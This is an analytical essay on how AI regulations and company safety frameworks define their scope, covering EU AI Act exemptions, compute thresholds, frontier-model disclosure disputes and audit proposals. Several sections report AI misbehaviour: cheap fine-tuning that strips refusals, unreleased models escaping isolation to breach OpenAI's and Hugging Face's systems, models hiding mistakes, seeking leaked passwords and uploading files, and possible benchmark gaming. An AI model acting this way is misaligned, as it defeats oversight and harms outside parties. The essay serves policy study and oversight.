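| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
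| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the relevant law for an official | Recommending a decision in the case |

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption. The system has to meet only one condition, and the provider doesn't have to assess separately whether it could cause serious harm. The Commission tries to compensate by reading the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It adds that an exempt system must not materially influence the decision.

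A system that profiles people can't be exempted under Article 6(3), even if it meets one of the four conditions. A system profiles people if it uses personal data to evaluate them, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. That task might qualify for exemption, but the software also evaluates the recruiters who made the decisions, so it is high-risk. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement about them. This rule should make most software that scores applicants, such as HireVue's, ineligible for the exemption.

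A provider might try to gain exemptions by splitting its software into smaller parts. Suppose a recruitment system has one module that extracts text from CVs, one that groups candidates by qualification, and one that recommends whom to interview. The provider could call the first two procedural and register them as exempt. The Commission would assess all three together if their joint output materially influences a decision, and would treat cooperating AI agents the same way. A module could keep its exemption only if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't feed into the decision.

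Before selling an exempt system, the provider must document why the exemption applies. The Commission expects the document to describe the system's intended purpose, the Annex III use it falls under, the condition that applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. Authorities can ask for this document, reclassify the system and order the provider to comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

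However, the EU records only one way out of the high-risk rules, the Article 6(3) exemption. That exemption is only for systems with an Annex III purpose, so a provider that denies having such a purpose has no exemption to document or register. The maker of the chatbot can therefore avoid both the high-risk rules and the paperwork by excluding recruitment from its stated purpose. A company that wants to avoid attention has good reason to do the same, and an authority that searches only the register of exemptions will not find it.

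### The dispute over public registration

Providers must also register exempt systems in an EU database. The public can search much of it, but systems for policing, migration and border control go in a restricted section. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the original version of the Omnibus, would have abolished the registration duty and kept only the internal document.

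Industry argued for abolishing the registration requirement because these systems are by definition not high-risk, so companies shouldn't have to register them as if they were. Software that detects duplicate forms poses little danger, and the authorities could still ask to see the company's assessment. Registration also takes staff time, which matters most to small companies with many minor products.

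In September 2023, more than 100 civil society groups asked legislators to remove the exemption from the draft Act, because it would let companies decide whether the rules applied to their own systems. Once the exemption was law, the public register became one of the few checks on it, and civil society groups then had to defend the register. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities warned that abolishing registration would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good grounds.

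The critics have the better argument. An authority can request an assessment only if it knows the system exists, and without a register it would depend on complaints, much as New York did. Registration also adds little work, since the provider has already written down its purpose and reasons. Many of the registered systems are harmless, as industry argues, but someone has to look at them to find out which.

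The final Omnibus kept the register, which Parliament and Council called "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it cut two items from each entry: the list of countries where the provider sells the system, and a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. The public will still see the system's purpose and the condition the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the condition applies. A provider might state that its recruitment tool performs a "preparatory task" without revealing whether the tool fetches documents or produces a shortlist. Most providers could have copied the summary from their own files in a few minutes, so cutting it saved them little work, and it removed the most useful part of the entry.

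### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 moves a provider's duties to another company in three situations:

- **Rebranding.** A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. A bank that sells a vendor's credit-scoring software as its own becomes the provider, though the two can allocate the duties differently by contract.
- **Substantial modification.** A company substantially changes a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
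- **Repurposing.** A company changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. This improves on a voluntary certificate, because another company takes on responsibility for uses that fall outside the original provider's. But the second company may be badly placed to carry out its duties.

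The insurer from the earlier example bought an AI assistant for reading claims. If it starts using the assistant to set people's health insurance premiums, an Annex III use that the software company forbids in all its materials, the insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage the system's risks, test it and write technical documentation for it, although it has never seen the code and a third company trained the model.

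Under the amended Article 25, the software company would normally have to give the insurer enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. Authorities can now fine a company that fails to do this. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The same exclusion therefore keeps the assistant, as supplied, out of the high-risk category and frees the software company from having to help the insurer that turned it into a high-risk system.

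The opt-out is reasonable, because without it a small software firm could have to spend months supporting a use it had refused to allow. But the people whose premiums the assistant sets had no part in that contract, and they must rely on the company that knows least about how the system works.

The insurer may have another way to get information. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with whoever supplies its AI models, components or services, covering the information and access it needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, but there is no exemption for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. The insurer could therefore argue that its suppliers owe it such an agreement. The suppliers could reply that the insurer broke their terms, and cancel its account. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines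 on Article 25, which may settle who is right.

An insurer that can't get the information should stop using the assistant to assess applicants. But it may continue without realizing that it has become a provider, perhaps because one analyst tried the assistant on a spreadsheet of applicants and found that it worked. Article 25 doesn't require anyone to tell the insurer, and a company that doesn't know it is a provider will not register.

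### The one-third compute test

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the trained components inside products such as chatbots. Providers must document how they made a model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce serious risks. An EU Code of Practice describes how providers can do this.

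Thousands of companies fine-tune such models, meaning they train them further on their own data. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission proposed that such a company becomes a model provider itself if its modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into the original model. If the original took 3×10^25 operations, the threshold is 1×10^25.

A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text). Suppose four companies modify a model that has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training the original model took about 6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion = 3×10^25 operations.

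| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to remove refusals | 10 million | 3×10^19 | 0.0003% |
| Training on a large medical library | 100 billion | 3×10^23 | 3% |
| Extended training in several languages | 3 trillion | 9×10^24 | 90% |
| Longer extended training | 4 trillion | 1.2×10^25 | 120% |

Only the last company becomes a model provider. The company that removed the model's refusals did about one millionth of the original amount of training, and it would have to do more than 300,000 times as much to reach the threshold for becoming a provider.

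Ten million tokens is a generous allowance. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful request. That model is old. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen its customers' data, but nobody can screen the data people use to train a downloaded model on their own machines.

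Removing a model's safeguards takes little computation because the model already has the dangerous knowledge. The original developer used a great deal of computation to teach it chemistry, and comparatively little to teach it which chemistry questions to refuse. The computation used to modify a model is therefore a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model has become, though it is a reasonable measure of how much the modification has added to its abilities.

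The threshold also rises with the amount of computation used to train the original model. For a small model that took 3×10^23 operations, the threshold is 1×10^23. The company in the third row of the table used 90 times that amount and still isn't a provider, because it started with a larger and presumably more capable model. A modifier that can't find out how much computation the original took has to use a fixed substitute, which for models with systemic risk is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. The third company would count as a provider under that substitute, so knowing the true figure can keep a modifier from being classed as one.

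The Commission had practical reasons to choose a test based on computation. A company can estimate the computation it used from its own records, and a hospital or start-up doesn't take on a model provider's paperwork every time it adapts a model. A test based on safeguards would be harder to apply. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals somewhat, so every company that fine-tunes a model would have to run safety tests to learn whether it had become a provider. One compromise would be to keep the computation test and add a rule for anyone who deliberately removes safeguards or advertises a model without them. The added rule wouldn't cover companies that weaken safeguards unintentionally, but it would cover the clearest cases and create little work for everyone else.

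As things stand, a cheap fine-tune that removes safeguards leaves these duties in place:

| Who | What they must still do |
|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | Meet a model provider's duties for the version it released |
| Company that only publishes the altered model | Nothing as a model provider |
| Company that sells a product built on it | Avoid banned practices, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and meet the high-risk rules if the declared purpose is in Annex III |
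| Person or company that uses the product | Avoid banned uses, and follow the rules for users of high-risk systems where they apply |

Criminal law applies to all of them. Even so, a company could sell a chatbot that explains how to make a poison, declare that it is for "general research", and fall outside both the high-risk rules and the duties of a model provider. If the product made sexual images of real people instead, the new ban would apply, because the seller would lack reasonable safeguards against a foreseeable use.

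## Which models and which stages frontier safety rules cover

The EU's high-risk rules depend largely on what a provider says its product is for. Rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, depend more on whether a model counts as "frontier" and whether its developer has released it. Developers first wrote such rules for themselves, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built on them. A powerful model can still fall outside some of these rules if its developer calls the release experimental or lets only its own staff use it.

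### What triggers a developer's own tests

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks. In each, the company names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't already address. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, major agents that only its staff will use, and smaller or updated models that are unexpectedly capable.

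OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. According to the technology site The Decoder, a model rated High needs safeguards before deployment, while a model rated Critical needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, but the company's management makes the final decision.

Other developers use different triggers. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". xAI said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a word like "meaningful", but xAI still had to decide which models the limit applied to.

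### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the report in which it normally describes a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a system card.

The next day, OpenAI published its revised framework and promised to release its findings "with each frontier model release". If OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, it didn't break that promise, but it had given outsiders no test for deciding which models were "frontier". In May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave fuller reasons, saying that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3, another OpenAI model, in intelligence.

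That argument is reasonable for overall ability, though o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1. It is less convincing for particular skills. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as much better at coding than GPT-4.5, which had received a system card two months earlier, and coding skill matters for cybersecurity risk. A model behind the frontier can also behave worse than its predecessors. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported that after both models were fine-tuned on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than the older GPT-4o.

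OpenAI probably didn't leave out its most dangerous model, so the exclusion does fairly well on the risk test. It does badly on disclosure, because customers learned of it only when a journalist asked. OpenAI could have answered most of the criticism with a short note at release that named the stronger model it had already tested.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google made a different argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It launched the model on 25 March 2025 as its most intelligent yet, labelled it "experimental", and within days offered it to free Gemini users. It did so without publishing a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

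Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch and two months before general availability, so it kept Doshi's promise. But in 2023 Google had also joined White House commitments to publish reports for all significant new public releases, and a model that anyone with a Google account can use is public in the ordinary sense, however it is labeled.

Google could have published its existing safety results alongside the experimental release and updated them later. Developers have good reason to release experimental models, since they learn from early users and can fix faults before businesses depend on the model. The model might therefore change after release, but that doesn't justify delaying the safety results.

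A similar dispute arose in February 2026. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had run further tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing makes this plausible, but Google hasn't confirmed it. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks broken safety promises, so she is a party to some of the disputes she describes.

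### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

The Midas Project's best-known allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning against the model itself deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI had safeguards against misuse by customers, but not against misalignment.

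OpenAI answered the point in the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It had meant to require them only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

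The reading makes some sense for safety, because a model that can break into computers but loses track of its plan after an hour is less likely to escape or carry out a long sabotage campaign. Still, several outsiders who read the framework found no ambiguity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, who thought OpenAI should have either admitted that it hadn't followed its plan or changed the plan before the release. Gallagher adds that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion about the wording.

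OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two conditions. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but applied the rating because it could not rule it out. For long-range autonomy, it treated a lack of evidence as enough to withhold the safeguards, while conceding that it had no robust test for this ability and was relying on substitutes. It might have reached a different conclusion if it had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy. The same system card reports that the US government's AI testing centre saw the model make new findings on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That falls short of running a campaign alone for weeks, but it doesn't obviously fit a model that lacks persistence.

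OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model and thought the results suggested that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring reviewed activity after it happened, and OpenAI accepted that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment.

This case comes closest to failing the timing test. OpenAI narrowed the rule in the same document that announced the first model it would have covered. The company may well have intended the narrower meaning from the start, since misalignment is mainly a worry for models that can act on their own. But outsiders can't check an intention that wasn't written down, and OpenAI could have corrected the wording before the model was ready.

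The dispute could also have had legal consequences, because California had by then made it illegal for large developers to break their own published frameworks. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The state's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Which developers the laws cover

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk are binding, but the Code of Practice is voluntary.

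| Rule | Models covered | Companies covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | All developers of such models, with most duties falling on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 training operations | Mainly developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Presumed above 10^25 training operations, or designated by the Commission | No minimum revenue | August 2025 |

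SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it) along with its own, so a technology group can't avoid the extra duties on large developers by putting its research in a subsidiary that sells nothing. An independent laboratory with no sales is exempt from those duties even if it has raised billions of dollars from investors, because the law measures revenue, not spending. Such a laboratory is also the most likely to keep its best model unreleased. The law uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that grows from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

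SB 53's computation total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. The law is less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2×10^26 operations and distils it into a small one with 3×10^24. The small model may keep much of the large one's ability, but its training took only 3% of California's threshold. The company could argue that it has built a new model rather than modified the old one.

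The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. OpenAI's framework instead covers a distilled model if its abilities rise unexpectedly. The New York test is easier to apply, but it could miss a capable model that was cheap to make. OpenAI's test follows ability more closely, but OpenAI decides which increases count as unexpected.

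### What the laws require before release, and without it

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may use the model to train its successor. Internal use can expose the company's systems to a model for months before any customer uses it.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could claim that exception for an experimental release, but the claim would be weak if it had offered the model free to the public, as Google did.

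SB 53 also covers internal use, although internal use doesn't trigger a transparency report. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight. It must review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. It must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months, but the summaries aren't made public.

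The company in the distillation example could therefore keep its large model for its staff and sell only the small one. If the small model isn't a frontier model, the company never has to publish a transparency report for either model. California would still receive the confidential summaries about the large model if the company's revenue were high enough.

Some duties under the EU's Code depend on the model's stage of development. A signatory must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computation threshold, or of knowing that it will, as the Act requires. It must assess risks throughout the model's life, at trigger points it defines, such as an amount of training or wider access. But the full safety report is due only when the developer places the model on the EU market. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses of ordinary general-purpose models but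 states that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. A developer that never sells its model in Europe could still dispute whether those duties had begun.

The RAISE Act follows the general approach of California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, rather than the 15 days SB 53 normally allows. The EU Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. An incident, not a release, triggers these duties, so they can cover a model that nobody outside the company has used.

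### Misbehaviour before release

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures are the best available evidence on whether release is the right trigger for safety rules. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, describes a model trained to work on long tasks. Limited use by the company's own staff revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

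The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of its models, with some safeguards reduced to reveal their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

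In September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, looked for leaked passwords to other services and uploaded files to public websites. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the incidents occurred during training and evaluation and involved unreleased models.

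| Cases | Stage | Would a rule triggered by release have applied in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of the long-running model | Internal use by staff | No |
| Hugging Face breach | Internal evaluation | No |
| Six cases disclosed in September | Training and evaluation | No |

Only the long-running model's failures clearly happened in internal use. The other cases happened earlier, so a rule that began with internal deployment would have come too late for them as well. OpenAI's own danger levels would not have helped much with the Hugging Face breach either. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model it rated Critical, the level that requires safeguards during development. OpenAI also says Astra played no part in the breach, so it can't have rated the models that did as Critical.

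Using release as the trigger can be defended in cases where testing exposes bad behaviour before it affects anyone outside the company, as when a model hides a mistake in a training exercise. Developers are supposed to find such behaviour before customers do, and they will find more of it where they look hardest. OpenAI also selected these cases itself, so they can't show what share of all misbehaviour happens before release. But this defence doesn't cover the case of Hugging Face, an outside company that suffered a real breach from unreleased models.

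Incident reporting rules also have gaps. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, and The Next Web notes that this doesn't fit cleanly into either of the Code's categories because it was not obviously a security breach or a serious harm. SB 53 counts some deception as a reportable incident even if nobody is injured, but only if the model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Reporting also depends on someone noticing the incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that OpenAI rated two further cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

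OpenAI has since moved many of its controls to earlier stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model above a certain ability uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluation. Previously it had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

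OpenAI also created a voluntary reporting process. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed limit for complex ones. But OpenAI can change these promises, as it changed its reading of the framework.

Early controls can take a lot of computation. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much as the activity it monitors. Outside checks would also be hard at this stage because a model in training changes constantly. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditing each version of an unreleased model may not be feasible. They find that the systems around the model, such as access controls and activity logs, change more slowly and can be checked with ordinary security skills. Auditing those systems would have been more useful in the Hugging Face case, since the models got out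 through weaknesses in them.

### What outside reviewers can examine

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, a company's own check on its procedures by staff who report to the board.

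The scores measure companies' written promises. A company may do more in practice than it promises, but a reader of its framework can judge only the promises. Stelling and colleagues also found that phrases such as "as appropriate" made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its promises.

Anthropic's policy at the time provided for an independent review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check whether Anthropic had run the required tests and sent the results to the right people, but not whether it was right to conclude that a model was safe enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has the same limit.

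Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 provides for regular public risk reports and, in some circumstances, for outside experts to review the reports' reasoning. Such a review goes beyond a procedural check, though Anthropic chose the circumstances. According to Gallagher, the new version also dropped the central commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds.

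OpenAI's framework allows outside testing when the company thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. Google's framework also leaves the use of outside evaluators to the company's judgement. Neither gives an auditor a standing right to examine whether the company applied its framework to the right models. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor with that right could have asked about long-range autonomy before the release. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover internal deployment as part of a review of the whole organisation.

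An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to get a yearly third-party audit of compliance with their own safety rules from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The 2030 start date was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

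Companies can also choose which document the law will hold them to. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. She says the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

OpenAI (2026) did something similar in May, when it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for Californian and European law. It described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Under the new framework, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including development, which allows OpenAI to assess risk at those stages more than it commits the company to doing so.

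One good reason to separate the two documents is that companies would make fewer ambitious promises if every one became legally binding. But a reader could easily assume that the state enforces the detailed policy. The separation also makes it unusually easy for a company to limit what the law covers, since it can take a commitment out of the law's reach without withdrawing it publicly.

### The case for thresholds

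A company can tell in advance whether a law with a fixed compute threshold applies to it, because it can estimate the computation for a training run before the run starts. It may not know what the model can do until training is finished. The certainty also helps regulators, who would otherwise have to argue about each model's abilities, as outsiders did over GPT-4.1.

Thresholds also exempt small developers. A university laboratory or a start-up with ten engineers would struggle to write a catastrophic-risk framework, and its models probably don't need one. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Gallagher, says the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set the best technical standards, so a light law may be better than a detailed one.

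The computation threshold will exempt fewer small developers over time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run takes 2×10^25 operations would reach California's threshold in 12 to 14 months. Small companies will then be exempt mainly because of the revenue test.

Developers can also use less computation in training for ordinary commercial reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than the older GPT-4.5 because it had found more efficient methods. A developer that cuts its costs this way isn't gaming the rules, but it could end up with a more capable model that falls below the regulatory threshold.

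### Whether developers design around them

The objection to thresholds is that developers can design models to stay below them. A developer could stop a training run at 9.9×10^25 operations, or split a product into models that each fall under the threshold. The disputes over these frameworks have produced no evidence that a developer limited its computation to avoid a law. The largest companies would have little reason to do so, since complying costs them far less than a weaker model would.

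There is better evidence that companies adjust what a threshold applies to. A week after xAI published its limit on lying, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Gallagher reports that xAI considered the limit irrelevant because the model was for coding. She replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in models that act on their own, as coding models do. This looks like the clearest case of scope gaming among the frameworks, because the limit was numerical, the model exceeded it by a wide margin, and xAI benefited from the exemption almost at once.

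xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside its limit. That could be a coincidence, or xAI may have trained the model until it passed. If the training made the model more honest, the threshold worked as intended. If it only taught the model to do well on MASK, xAI improved the reported result without reducing the risk. A single score can't distinguish the two.

Gallagher quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its original policy, as saying that the old rules created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because crossing a threshold could have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. His account is evidence of pressure on the people who apply the thresholds, but he has an interest in defending both his employer and its decision to change the policy.

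Tax researchers detect this kind of behaviour by looking for bunching, such as unusually many people reporting incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Nobody can yet do the same for AI models with much confidence, because few developers publish how much computation they use and California's transparency reports don't have to include it.

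## Proposals to take the choice of scope away from the company

Many of the disputes over frontier models were about a developer's own decision on which of its models a rule covered. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine the whole company instead of the models it selects. A US government rule for cloud services already sets the scope of a security assessment by what could affect the government's data.

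### Auditing the company instead of a model

Brundage and colleagues want to prevent abstraction errors, such as treating the audit of one HireVue product as a verdict on the whole company. They describe four ways such errors can happen at an AI developer.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The auditor checks the main product, but an internal tool has wider permissions |
| Configuration drift | The developer loosens a filter or adds a tool after the audit |
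| Safe parts, unsafe whole | A model refuses a harmful request in a chat but helps to carry it out as part of an agent |
| Boundary mismatch | The public service is secure, but a thief can copy the model from a research server and run it without safeguards |

Auditors can make all four mistakes without anyone gaming the scope, because it is easy to examine whatever is most visible instead of what is riskiest.

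Under the proposal, auditors would look at a company's models, the systems around them, its computing hardware, and its governance (who makes decisions and whether staff follow the rules). They could use hardware records to check whether the company has listed all its models. Suppose the records show that its chips did 10×10^25 operations in a year, but its declared work accounts for only 7×10^25. The missing 3×10^25 would be enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The auditor would then know to ask about the gap, which might be explained by failed experiments.

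The audits would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting critical files; information security failures, such as the theft of a model; and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't cover emotional dependence and similar harms. Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every incident that involved a frontier system and did very significant harm.

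The proposal is limited to frontier developers that keep their model weights private, and it leaves out companies that only build on other developers' models. It would not cover HireVue or the software company that supplied the insurer.

Inside that boundary, the auditor would have much more control than usual. They could widen the inquiry if they found something worrying, and they would list each exclusion in their report with the reason for it, including any refusal of access. If the company withheld something without adequate justification, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

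### Conclusions that lapse

An audit of the whole company can still go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. After a material change, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed it. For example, if an auditor had cleared a model that couldn't browse the web, the auditor's conclusion would no longer hold once the developer gave the model a browser.

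They suggest checking governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the model's behaviour automatically all the time. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. If the developer decides, it regains some of the control over scope that the proposal takes away, because it can describe a risky update as minor.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

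Audits also differ in how much the auditor verifies rather than takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, over weeks or a few months, with some internal documents | Most of what the company says, including about its training processes | $300,000 to $600,000 |
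| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, over months, with staff interviews and repeats of some internal tests | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, over several years, with full access to models and computing records | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
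| AAL-4, very high | All of this continuously, plus tamper-evident hardware records and surprise inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

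Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. But the presumption that everything a company does is in scope applies only at AAL-3. At AAL-1, a company could still offer its best-behaved system for audit, so the levels that are practical now leave the company much of the choice the proposal is meant to remove.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because an auditor would have to show that nothing important was missing. An employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick or switch off a safety filter in seconds, and either act may leave little trace. Also, the records that would prove a company's honesty are often the ones competitors would most like to steal. Arms inspectors have the same problem with weapons sites. Cryptography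 might let a company prove a fact about its training without revealing anything else, but the available methods were too slow for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimated that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

### What should trigger an audit

A rule about what auditors examine doesn't determine which companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. GPT-4.1 would very probably have qualified, because a model can trail its developer's best and still fall within that one-year limit.

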